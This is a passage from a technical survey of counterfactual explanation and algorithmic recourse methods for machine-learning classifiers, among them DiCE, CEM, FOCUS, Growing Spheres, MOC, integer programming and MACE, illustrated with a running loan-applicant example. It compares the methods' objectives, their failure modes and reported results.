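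The choice of permitted actions mattered even more in a simulated loan problem with eight candidate graphs. The strict method found advice for 922 of 1,000 applicants when they could change their savings directly, and for 19 when they couldn't. The 19 rose to 202 when the advice had to work under only half the graphs.

### Causal advice for large numbers of applicants

Causal recourse is also slow to compute. The generator must select which features to act on and how far to move them, and 20 changeable features can be combined in more than a million ways. The methods above repeat this search for every applicant. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest limiting actions to about three features when there are too many combinations to try.

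*CARMA* (Majumdar and Valera, 2024) replaces the repeated search with neural networks trained to predict its result. It starts with a causal normalizing flow, an invertible network trained on the data and the causal graph. The flow first converts a person's record into estimates of the background terms, which is the abduction step. A second network then selects which features to change, and a third selects by how much. Running the flow in reverse gives the person's features after the action. Training doesn't require examples of correct advice, and the trained system produces advice for each new applicant almost immediately. Majumdar and Valera report that this advice came close to that of a search with perfect causal knowledge.

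CARMA still needs a correct causal graph without hidden common causes, and a classifier that supplies gradients. It also has no built-in check that its counterfactuals are plausible. Budde and colleagues added one to the faster generator they built in their study of individual constraints on CARMA.

### Whether an explanation needs causes at all

Wachter and colleagues avoided all these difficulties by leaving causes out. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of what the score would have been if certain variables had differed and "all other variables had remained constant". Such a statement describes what a decision depends on, even if the decision-maker is wrong about the world. They give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. Saying that this trust would vanish if the person had a different star sign is true and informative, even though star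 signs don't affect honesty. Similarly, the bank can establish that an income of £45,000 would have been enough without knowing how a raise affects anyone's savings.

This argument works well for two of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, understanding a decision and contesting it, but less well for the third, showing people what to change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera reply that a generator used for advice always makes a causal assumption, even if unstated, that either the features don't influence one another or people can hold the others fixed without effort. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues add that an explicit causal graph at least lets applicants and banks dispute the assumptions. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated the problem by suggesting that changes in income be calculated together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic world.

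A bank can state the £45,000 figure as a fact about its classifier without a causal model, but it needs one before it tells the applicant that a particular raise will be enough.

### Getting approved without becoming a better borrower

Even correct causal advice may change only the classifier's decision and not the real outcome it predicts. A loan applicant who borrows from family to increase a bank balance may get the loan without being any more likely to repay it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a changed decision *acceptance* and a changed real outcome *improvement*. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor can be admitted by hiding symptoms with cough drops, but only something like vaccination lowers the risk of infection.

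König and colleagues argue that recourse should aim for improvement. A bank that guarantees approval in return for a cosmetic change has committed itself to a wrong decision. If it gives no guarantee, the applicant may make the change and find that a newer classifier ignores it. Their generator adds the real outcome Y to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome likely enough:

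γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after action a, given the person's original record) ≥ a chosen level.

The search therefore considers only actions on causes of the outcome. This also preserves the relationship that the classifier learned, provided there are no hidden common causes, whereas acting on a symptom breaks its link to the disease and makes the classifier less accurate.

If the average score after the action equals γ, we can also work out how often people will be approved. Let t be the approval threshold and η the share approved. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most t, so γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

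η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95 per cent chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance of approval, while a 75 per cent chance guarantees only 50 per cent.

König and colleagues tested this on four simulated datasets. In one, classifiers predicted programming skill from its causes, such as a degree, and from indicators of it, such as the number of changes a person had submitted on GitHub. Ordinary counterfactuals and acceptance-focused causal recourse recommended only that people polish their GitHub profiles, and almost nobody's skill improved. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. These changes take far more work, but other classifiers trained on the same data nearly always accepted people who made them, and rarely accepted people who had only polished their profiles. The experiments assumed correct causal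 knowledge, and the method needs more of it than ordinary causal recourse because the causal model must also include the causes of the outcome.

A bank could instead change its classifier so that cosmetic changes no longer help applicants. König and colleagues decided against this because features that are easy to manipulate can also be highly predictive, so relying on them less may reduce accuracy. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does change the classifier, using a linear scoring rule designed to account for how people will respond to its advice. The model separates each action's effect on the features from its effect on the true outcome. Opening dummy credit card accounts, for example, can raise a credit score without making the person more likely to repay.

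The researchers compared their rule with one trained as if nobody would respond to the advice, using simulated loan applicants and records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The stronger the response, the larger the advantage of the rule that anticipated it. Effects also spread well beyond the features people acted on. In the loan data, for example, savings changed substantially even when the researchers made it impossible to act on them directly. However, even the Taiwanese clients' "true" outcomes were scores from a logistic regression on their features, so the experiment doesn't show whether real clients who followed the advice would have repaid their debts.

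## Gradient search in feature space: Wachter, DiCE and CEM

Software trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces errors on known examples. Wachter and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and adjusted the person's data, following the classifier's gradient in small steps until the score came close to a target. Training software can compute this gradient with almost no extra code, which helps explain why so many later generators, including DiCE and CEM, are variations on the same search.

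### Wachter's objective and search loop

The search minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) over x′,

where y′ is the target score, d is the distance from the factual, and λ sets how much a missed target counts against distance. If λ is small, the cheapest option is to leave the applicant's data alone. If λ is large, the search will accept almost any distance to get near the target. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the loop finds it by trial:

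1. Choose a target score, a tolerance, a small λ and random starting values for x′.
2. Minimise the objective over x′ with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ and repeat step 2.
4. Run the whole loop again from other random starting values and keep the best result.

Some later papers attach λ to the distance instead, so λ must decrease to bring the score closer to the target. The direction is easy to get wrong. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) puts λ on the distance but still describes the loop as increasing it. Before setting λ in a software library, it is worth checking which convention the code follows.

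### The search on the loan applicant

Suppose the bank sets the target to 1, measures distance with l₁ and stops as soon as the score passes 0.5. The applicant is at (0, 0) with a score of 0.12. The table shows where the search settles for several values of λ from two starting points. It lists only income and the score because savings end at 0 in every case.

| λ | Starting from the applicant's data, (0, 0) | Starting from (1.5, 0.5) |
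|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 0, score 0.12 | Income 0, score 0.12 |
| 2.1 | Income 0, score 0.12 | Income 1.05, score 0.52 |
| 2.71 | Income 1.23, score 0.61 | Income 1.23, score 0.61 |
| 5 | Income 1.52, score 0.74 | Income 1.52, score 0.74 |
| 20 | Income 2.00, score 0.88 | Income 2.00, score 0.88 |

When the search starts from the applicant's own data, it doesn't move until λ reaches about 2.7, and then income jumps to 1.23, well past the boundary at 1. Each extra unit of income reduces the score penalty at a rate of 4λs(1 − s)², where s is the current score, and adds 1 to the distance. At s = 0.12 the reduction is only 0.37λ, so moving doesn't lower the total loss until λ exceeds 2.70. But the sigmoid gets steeper toward the boundary, so once income starts to rise, the penalty falls faster with each step until the score reaches one third. The rate of reduction then declines, but it doesn't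 fall back to 1 until the score reaches 0.61.

Savings stay at zero because a unit of savings has half the effect on the score that a unit of income has, but adds just as much to the distance penalty. When the benefit of another unit of income only just offsets its penalty, a unit of savings offsets only half of its own, which is how l₁ produces sparse advice. Under a squared Euclidean distance, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the search would raise savings too.

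(In practice the zeros aren't exact. Adam takes steps of finite size, so it tends to hover around zero savings and may return 0.01 or −0.01. DiCE and CEM each have a way of cleaning this up.)

The search overshoots because the objective penalises any score below 1, although the bank only requires a score above 0.5. It returns an income of 1.23, or about £48,400, when just over £45,000 would be enough. Raising λ in larger steps makes the overshoot worse. If the loop doubled λ each round, from 1 to 2 to 4, it would skip past 2.7 and return an income of 1.43. If it had to reach a score within 0.05 of the target, it would return about £67,100.

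Setting the target to exactly 0.5 causes the opposite problem. The distance term always pulls back towards the factual, so the minimum lies just on the refused side. Even at λ = 100, the loan applicant would score 0.49. The target therefore has to be slightly above the bank's threshold.

The second row of the table shows why Wachter and colleagues used random restarts. At λ = 2.1, the objective is 1.63 at the applicant's data, (0, 0), and 1.52 at an income of 1.05, so the second point is better. But the objective rises before it falls to that point, so a search that starts at (0, 0) and only goes downhill never leaves. Even with two features and the simplest possible classifier, the search can get stuck in a local minimum. A run that starts on the far side of the rise finds the better point, where the income is only about £700 above the boundary.

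Wachter and colleagues also suggested offering the different minima from these restarts as alternatives. This applicant would get only one option, because every successful run ends with the same advice to raise income. An applicant who can't raise their income needs a generator designed to produce varied counterfactuals.

### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

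(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

The first two terms are Wachter's, averaged over the set, with a different penalty for missing the wanted decision. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of K, a matrix with a row and a column for each counterfactual and entries Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). An entry is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant is therefore 0 if any two counterfactuals coincide and approaches 1 when all of them are far from one another.

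With two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². DiCE averages distances over features, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) are 0.3 apart and have a determinant of 0.41. For (1, 0) and (0, 2), the distance is 1.5 and the determinant is 0.84. All three points have the same score, so the choice between the pairs depends only on distance and diversity. Mothilal and colleagues chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 after trying a grid of values. With those weights (and leaving out the MAD scaling), the second pair's distance penalty is 0.10 higher and its diversity term is 0.43 higher, so DiCE chooses it. The applicant sees both "earn more" and "save more". If λ₂ were below about 0.23, DiCE would choose the near-duplicates.

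Mothilal and colleagues rejected squared error as the score penalty because it rewards pushing the score all the way to 1. They used a hinge loss instead, which is max(0, 1 − logit) when the wanted decision is approval. The logit is the input to the sigmoid, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2 for the loan classifier. The penalty falls linearly until the logit reaches 1 and is zero beyond that. In the loan example this removes the local minimum, because the penalty's gradient no longer depends on how flat the sigmoid is. A neural network's logit can be a nonlinear function of the features, so local minima can remain.

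The hinge limits overshoot but doesn't eliminate it. A logit of 1 corresponds to a score of 0.73. For a single counterfactual with the paper's weights, the exact minimum for the loan applicant is an income of 1.5, or £52,500, which is a larger change than Wachter's method produced at λ = 2.71.

DiCE doesn't include sparsity in the objective, because a count of changed features has no useful gradient. Instead, after the search, it resets the continuous features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays the same. For example, it could reset savings in (1.05, 0.1) and still have a valid counterfactual. It keeps larger changes and changes of category, even when they are unnecessary.

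### How well DiCE worked

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, covering income, bail decisions and two kinds of lending, with 500 people from each. For neural networks with one hidden layer, nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct for every set size up to ten. Restarting Wachter's search from random points did well on one lending dataset but badly on the bail data, where most of the counterfactuals in a set of ten were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's sets were also more diverse, by up to eleven times on continuous features, but its counterfactuals were further from the original inputs.

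The near-perfect validity doesn't hold on every dataset. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), DiCE with its default weights reached 100 per cent validity on two credit datasets, but its average validity on hospital triage data ranged from 99 per cent down to 68.

Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether DiCE's sets help someone guess how the classifier behaves nearby. As a stand-in for a person, they used a rule that gives each new case the classifier's decision on the most similar example. With the original record and four of DiCE's counterfactuals as examples, the rule had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.44 on the income data. LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the case, scored 0.19. But on most datasets, counterfactuals from random restarts did about as well as DiCE's, so the benefit seems to come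 more from having several counterfactuals than from their diversity.

The paper's individual examples are less encouraging as advice. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one counterfactual with an income above $50,000 was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. For a borrower whom the classifier expected to default, all four counterfactuals improved the loan grade, which the lender assigns. One of them also shortened a 26-year credit history to 23 years. On the bail data, changing a defendant's race was enough to reverse a decision. The defendant can't act on that result, but it is important to an auditor.

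DiCE lets users fix features and set ranges, which would prevent some of these, but it can't prevent impossible combinations because it changes each feature separately. In the income data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half suggested a lower one. Mothilal and colleagues filtered these out after the search, using rules such as "more education means a higher age", and noted that building the rules into the search would be more efficient.

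DiCE is still a common baseline, for instance in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). That paper calls DiCE model-agnostic, but the 2019 version needs the classifier's gradients, and its designers left black-box classifiers for future work.

### CEM: what is missing from the input

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) explains a classification by what the input contains and what it lacks. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, model this on medical diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The symptoms present are *pertinent positives*, the smallest part of the input that is enough for the diagnosis. The absent ones are *pertinent negatives*, the smallest additions that would change it. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*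 (2020) points out that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual, so this half of CEM is a counterfactual generator.

To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for a change δ that minimises

c · (score penalty) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The score penalty compares the original class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once that other score is higher by a chosen margin. The weight c has the same role as Wachter's λ. It starts at 0.1, and CEM adjusts it over nine searches of 1,000 steps each, multiplying it by ten whenever a search fails to change the class. From all the points that do change the class, CEM keeps the one with the smallest combined l₁ and l₂ penalty, so it can return to a point with a smaller penalty if the search overshoots.

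The two middle terms form the elastic net, a penalty that statisticians use to select a few useful variables from many. The l₁ part encourages leaving features unchanged, and the l₂ part discourages very large changes. How sparse the result is depends on β. On the loan boundary, the change with the smallest penalty is 0.8 + 0.1β in income and (2 − β)/5 in savings, for β up to 2. With the paper's β of 0.1, that gives (0.81, 0.38), almost the same as under straight-line distance. The change in savings falls to zero only when β reaches 2.

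CEM's optimiser, FISTA, handles the l₁ term separately. After each gradient step it moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero, so features don't hover around their original values as they do with Adam. (The amount in the paper is β itself, where the standard algorithm would use β times the step size. In practice the search therefore favours sparsity more than the formula suggests.)

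### The optional autoencoder

Of the three methods, only CEM measures whether a counterfactual resembles real data, using the last term of its objective. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on real examples, it reconstructs realistic inputs accurately and unusual ones poorly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a penalty for implausible counterfactuals.

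A simple autoencoder for the loan data would store the average of income and savings and use it as the value of both. It would rebuild (0.67, 0.67) perfectly but turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. With γ = 100, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues used when they included the autoencoder term, the best boundary point moves from (0.81, 0.38) to about (0.67, 0.66), which is among the real applicants. In CARLA, Pawelczyk and colleagues accordingly class plain CEM as independence-based and the version with an autoencoder term as dependence-based.

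Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder only for images of handwritten digits, where it made the changes easier to recognise. They left it out for a brain-scan dataset, which was too small to train one, and for procurement data, where they thought any combination of allowed values was reasonable.

In the procurement test, experts judged explanations for 45 invoices that a network had rated as low, medium or high risk. They accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives. Every pertinent negative changed the classification. The experts accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2 per cent for the best competing method, a difference of about one invoice.

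CEM looks for the nearest other class, whether or not it is a better outcome, which makes sense for explaining a decision but not for recourse. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on a list of forbidden parties. Adding the vendor to that list would have raised the risk to high. The loan example has only two classes, so the nearest other class for a rejected applicant is always approval. But pertinent negatives can only add to the input. If the bank also recorded debts, paying one off would be a removal, so CEM would not find it.

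### FOCUS: gradients for decision trees

Gradient search requires that a small change to the input change the score a little, which usually doesn't happen in a decision tree. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income above 1. The decision is the same at incomes of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so the gradient at 0 is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The same is true of tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many trees and are among the most widely used classifiers for tabular data.

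*FOCUS* (Lucic, Haned and colleagues, 2019) solves this by searching on a smoothed copy of the classifier. It replaces each yes/no split with a sigmoid centred on the threshold, so an applicant with an income of 0.9 goes mostly down the "refuse" branch and partly down the "approve" branch. Each leaf's weight is the product of these shares along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves. *FOCUS* smooths the final vote between trees in a similar way.

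Steeper sigmoids make the copy closer to the real tree but give the search less slope to follow. With a steepness of 2, the smoothed split at income 1 has a slope of 0.21 for an applicant at 0, which is enough to follow. With a steepness of 5, the slope is only 0.03. Lucic and colleagues found that their copies agreed with the originals on at least 70 per cent of cases. Because the two can still disagree often, FOCUS uses the copy only for directions and checks the decision on the original trees. While the original decision stands, the search follows the smoothed score. Once the decision changes, only the distance term remains, and it pulls the point back towards the factual.

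Lucic and colleagues compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking, an earlier method that finds the smallest change that flips a single tree's prediction, though that change may not flip the whole ensemble's. Across 36 combinations of dataset, classifier and distance measure, FOCUS's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs on average in 20 and Feature Tweaking's in 8, with no significant difference in the rest. Feature Tweaking tended to do better on single-tree classifiers, where only one tree has to flip.

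FOCUS also found a valid counterfactual for every person in every setting, which Feature Tweaking did not. The researchers chose the steepness and other hyperparameters partly to achieve this, which weakens the evidence. They also removed all categorical features, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles variables such as job type or housing status.

### Crossing the boundary where no data lie

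When these methods fail, they typically produce a point that gets the desired classification but resembles no real applicant. Wachter's objective contains only the classifier's score and the distance from the original applicant. It uses other people's data only to scale each feature, which doesn't capture which combinations of values are common. The search follows the gradient, making the change that raises the score fastest even if no real applicant has the resulting combination of values.

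Suppose the gap between income and savings among the bank's applicants has a standard deviation of 0.3. At (1.23, 0) the gap is 1.23, about four standard deviations. If gaps follow a bell curve, fewer than one applicant in 10,000 has one that large. Overshoot makes this worse, since every extra step in income moves the applicant further from the cluster. DiCE's diversity term can too, because it can make counterfactuals differ by spreading them into empty regions. A formula as simple as the loan classifier may still give a reasonable score there, but a neural network had no training examples in such a region, so its approval may be an error.

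Researchers in computer security look for such errors deliberately. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible in an image, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues described the target of DeepFool, an algorithm that finds the smallest change that alters an image's classification, as "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change few, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They concluded that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input.

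Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues worked out the connection for classifiers whose logit is linear, w·x + b. With λ on a squared straight-line distance and a target logit of 0, Wachter's method changes the input by

δ = −(w·x + b) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w,

and DeepFool changes it by the same expression without λ. Both move straight towards the boundary, and as λ shrinks to 0 the two answers become identical. In the loan example w is (2, 1) and the applicant's logit is −2, so both arrive at (0.8, 0.4), the nearest boundary point. An attack by the researchers Carlini and Wagner moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends on its settings.

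(The paper states that the match with DeepFool is exact at a particular non-zero λ, but its derivation loses a factor of 1/λ. For the loan applicant that value would be 1.25, and the correct formula then gives (0.64, 0.32), which scores only 0.40.)

The similarity also holds on real data. On income and criminal-justice records, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them. For neural networks, the rankings from Wachter's method and the two attacks had average correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. The researchers used straight-line distance and let every feature change to make the comparison fair to the attacks. With the l₁ distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, and with some features fixed, the overlap would probably be smaller. The changes made by C-CHVAE, a generator that searches latent codes, correlated just as strongly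 with those of an attack that also uses a generative model.

Similar algorithms produce counterfactuals and adversarial examples, yet only counterfactuals are treated as explanations. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the difference lies in what the changes mean to people. We can picture and reason about having a higher income, but a faint pattern of altered pixels means nothing to us. Lucic and colleagues attribute the difference to intent, and add that an adversarial example must lead to an incorrect decision.

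By that last criterion, the loan applicant can't tell from the advice alone which kind they have received. The counterfactual is sound if people with an income of 1.23 and no extra savings do repay their loans. Otherwise, following the advice would lead the bank's classifier to misclassify the applicant.

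## Search without gradients: random sampling, integer programming and logic solvers

If the bank buys its credit scores from another company, its generator may be able to submit applications and read the decisions but not compute gradients. A tree ensemble has no useful gradients even when the bank owns it, unless a method such as FOCUS smooths the trees first. Random and evolutionary searches work in both cases because they need only the classifier's outputs. Even where gradients exist, following them can't prove that no smaller change would have worked. Integer programs and logic solvers can prove that a counterfactual is minimal or that none exists, but they need the classifier's full formula.

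### Growing Spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for people who have one record and access to the classifier's decisions, but no other data. The search works outwards from the record:

1. Draw random points in a ball around the factual.
2. If any of them gets the wanted decision, halve the radius and draw again, until none does.
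3. Sample the surrounding layers one at a time, moving outwards, until a layer contains a point with the wanted decision.
4. Take the closest such point and reset its features to their original values, smallest change first. Stop when a reset would undo the decision.

For the loan applicant, suppose the first ball has a radius of 1. About 2 per cent of it lies past the boundary, so the search halves the radius to 0.5, where every point is refused. The next layer runs from 0.5 to 1, and approved points appear just beyond a radius of 0.894, near (0.8, 0.4). With 1,000 points per layer, the closest approved point would typically be about 0.91 from the applicant. The search then tries resetting savings, the smaller change, but this lowers the score to about 0.40, which means refusal. (Resetting income instead would lower it to 0.17.) The search therefore stops, and the applicant is told to raise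 both income and savings.

Laugel and colleagues wanted to minimise straight-line distance plus a penalty γ for each changed feature. With γ set to 1, as in their experiments, the total is 2.89 for (0.8, 0.4) and 2 for (1, 0). Growing Spheres misses the better point because it minimises distance first and the number of changed features second. Once it has found the nearest point, it can undo the change to a feature but can't move the others further to compensate.

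(The printed pseudocode also skips a layer. It moves both radii outwards before it draws the first one, so in this example it would sample from 1 to 1.5 and miss the nearest approved points. With very thin layers the loss is negligible.)

Growing Spheres works with any classifier that returns decisions, and any counterfactual it returns is valid because the classifier has already assigned that exact point to the desired class. It offers no guarantee about distance. Laugel and colleagues used layers 0.001 wide with 10,000 points in each. At those settings, the search for the loan applicant would take about nine million queries, probably more than a closed service would allow. The search also has no way to check whether a point is realistic. Its stated aim was to explain the classifier, even if the examples were absurd.

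### Evolutionary search

MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), which Dandl and colleagues introduced in 2020, also needs only the classifier's predictions and a sample of data. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package that includes it, MOC minimises four quantities: the gap between the prediction and the desired one, the distance from the factual, the number of changed features, and a measure of implausibility based on the data. Users can also hold features fixed and set ranges.

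MOC treats the four quantities as separate objectives, so nobody has to choose weights for combining them. It uses a modified genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, creates new ones by combining and mutating existing ones, and favours those that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four quantities and better on at least one. The modifications let the algorithm handle mixed data types and keep the candidates spread out across the features. The candidates left at the end form a *Pareto set*, and *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) notes that a user can read the trade-offs directly from it.

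Three of the four boundary points in the loan example would remain if distance is the sum of the changes. The point (1, 0) is the nearest, (0.67, 0.67) is the most plausible, and (0.8, 0.4) is between them in both distance and plausibility. The point (0, 2) would be eliminated because (1, 0) changes the same number of features, is nearer and is closer to real applicants. The pensioner about to sell a house would have to declare income fixed before the search to get (0, 2) as a recommendation.

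Validity is only one of MOC's four aims, so the Pareto set can include points that the bank would refuse. The applicant's unchanged record is one of them, since its distance and number of changes are both zero. A bank using MOC therefore has to filter out the points it would refuse, and it has no proof that a better point doesn't exist.

### Integer programming for linear classifiers

The Actionable Recourse method of Ustun and colleagues gives such a proof for linear classifiers. For each feature that a person can change, the bank lists the permitted changes and what each one costs. An integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, then picks one entry per feature ("no change" is always on the list) to

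minimise the total cost, subject to Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −w·x.

Here aⱼ is the chosen change to feature j, wⱼ is the classifier's weight on that feature, and w·x is the person's current total, including the constant term. For the loan applicant, the condition is 2a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2. The solver looks up the costs in a list, so they can follow any pattern, and features can be yes/no or whole numbers.

Suppose the bank allows changes in steps of 0.4 and looks for the smallest total change. The best action is then to raise income by 1.2, to £48,000, which gives a score of 0.60. Raising income by 0.8 and savings by 0.4 gives the same total change but only reaches the boundary, and this bank requires a score above it. Ustun and colleagues' condition accepts boundary points, so a bank with a strict rule should add a small margin. With steps of 0.1, the best action would be to raise income by 1.1.

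To offer alternatives, the generator forbids the combination of features it has just changed and solves the program again. The resulting list is called a *flipset*. For one person refused credit, the options included raising the latest card payment from $0 to $790, or raising it to $515 and having two recent months with a zero balance instead of one.

If the program has no solution for a linear classifier, the person has no recourse, provided that the grid includes each feature's most favourable limit and those limits don't depend on one another. The best score the person can reach comes from pushing every feature to that limit, so the grid can't miss recourse that exists, however coarse it is in between. Suppose the applicant can raise income and savings by at most 0.7 each. Raising both by that much gives 2.1, which is enough. But a grid of 0 and 0.4 reaches only 1.2, so the bank would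 wrongly certify that the applicant has no recourse. Adding 0.7 to the grid fixes this.

Ustun and colleagues used these certificates to audit whole models. They trained nine logistic regressions on records of 30,000 credit card clients, varying only the strength of the penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The error rate hardly changed. Models trained with a small penalty gave everyone recourse, but fewer people had recourse under stronger penalties because those models dropped features that people could change. The median maximum percentile shift rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A bank that chose among these models on accuracy alone could leave some clients without recourse for almost no gain in accuracy. In a second audit, on German credit data, the cost of recourse differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model didn't use gender.

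A provably optimal action can still be bad advice. In another of the audits, the flipset for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The change improved the person's score from the classifier, and the list of permitted actions didn't exclude it.

### Linear stand-ins for non-linear classifiers

For a non-linear classifier, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model around the person's record, as LIME does, and running the integer program on that model. The CARLA benchmark tests this combination as AR-LIME. It works with any classifier that returns scores, but it loses both guarantees. The optimal action for the linear model may not change the real classifier's decision, and a proof that the linear model offers no recourse does not establish that the real classifier offers none.

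Suppose the bank's classifier gives no extra credit for income above 0.8. Its behavior near the applicant's record is unchanged, so a linear model fitted there still gives income twice the weight of savings, and the program recommends raising income alone. But with savings at 0, the classifier's score never exceeds 0.40, so no raise is large enough to change the decision. The linear model is accurate near the applicant, where the samples are, but wrong at the decision boundary, which the recommended change has to cross.

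Even a fairly good fit often fails, because the program looks for the easiest action and stops at the first grid point past the fitted boundary. If the real boundary is slightly further away, the applicant is still refused. Checking each action against the real classifier would catch these failures, and requiring actions to clear the fitted boundary by a margin would prevent some of them.

### MACE: minimality by repeated yes/no checks

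*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) presents MACE, a generator that translates the non-linear classifier itself into a logical formula that is true exactly when a given input receives a given decision. In a decision tree, each path to a leaf becomes a statement such as "income is above 1, savings are above 0, and the decision is approval". In a neural network, each ReLU unit becomes a statement that either its weighted input z is at least 0 and it outputs z, or z is negative and it outputs 0.

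MACE adds the conditions that the point must get the wanted decision, respect the person's constraints and lie within a distance δ of the original input. A satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether any values can make a formula true, either finds such a point or proves that none exists. MACE then adjusts δ and repeats the check.

For the loan applicant, suppose the summed change can be at most 4. The solver first finds an approved point within 2, then proves there is none within 1, since raising income by 1 only reaches the boundary. It next finds approved points within 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. After these five checks, the bank has an approved point at most 1.125 away and a proof that the minimum is greater than 1. Each check halves the gap, so narrowing it to a thousandth of the full range takes ten checks in total, and narrowing it to a hundred-thousandth takes 17.

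For decision trees, random forests, logistic regressions and ReLU networks, MACE returns a valid counterfactual whose distance from the input is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. The networks have to be small, because some searches took hours even on the paper's networks, which had two hidden layers of ten units. The "model-agnostic" in the paper's title means that the same procedure covers all these classifiers. MACE still needs their full internal structure, so it can't explain a closed service.

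Proven minima are also useful for auditing. Karimi and colleagues trained a random forest on an income dataset and used MACE to explain 500 unfavourable predictions. The nearest counterfactual, measured by summed change, altered the person's age in 20 per cent of cases. When they reran MACE on those cases with age fixed, the distance doubled on average. Because MACE's minima are proven, the increase must come from the forest's reliance on age, whereas a heuristic search could have added to it by missing the nearest counterfactual.

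### Tree ensembles

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a tree ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017) therefore proposed a shortcut, Feature Tweak (the "Feature Tweaking" that Lucic and colleagues compared with FOCUS), and tried it on turning low-quality online advertisements into high-quality ones. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), which adopted it for its speed and because it accommodates extra constraints, breaks it into three steps:

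1. In each tree, list the leaves that give the wanted decision.
2. For each of these leaves, work out the cheapest change that takes the person there.
3. Test every such change on the whole ensemble and keep the cheapest one that flips its decision.

Because Feature Tweak tests these changes only one at a time, it can miss a smaller change that combines them. Suppose three trees vote on the loan and approval takes two votes. The first tree approves anyone with income above 0.6, the second anyone with savings above 0.5, and the third only people with both above 1.5. Meeting either of the first two conditions alone wins only one vote. Only the third tree's leaf flips the decision, so Feature Tweak returns an increase of 1.5 in both features, a summed change of 3. Raising income by just over 0.6 and savings by just over 0.5 would have been enough. If the third tree refused everyone, Feature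 Tweak would find no counterfactual.

In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) ran Feature Tweak on forests of 100 trees and five datasets. It found no valid counterfactual for 41 to 93 per cent of queries. They also tested a version of DiCE that samples points instead of following gradients. It failed on 1 to 17 per cent of queries, and its valid counterfactuals were on average up to 4.8 times as far from the query as necessary.

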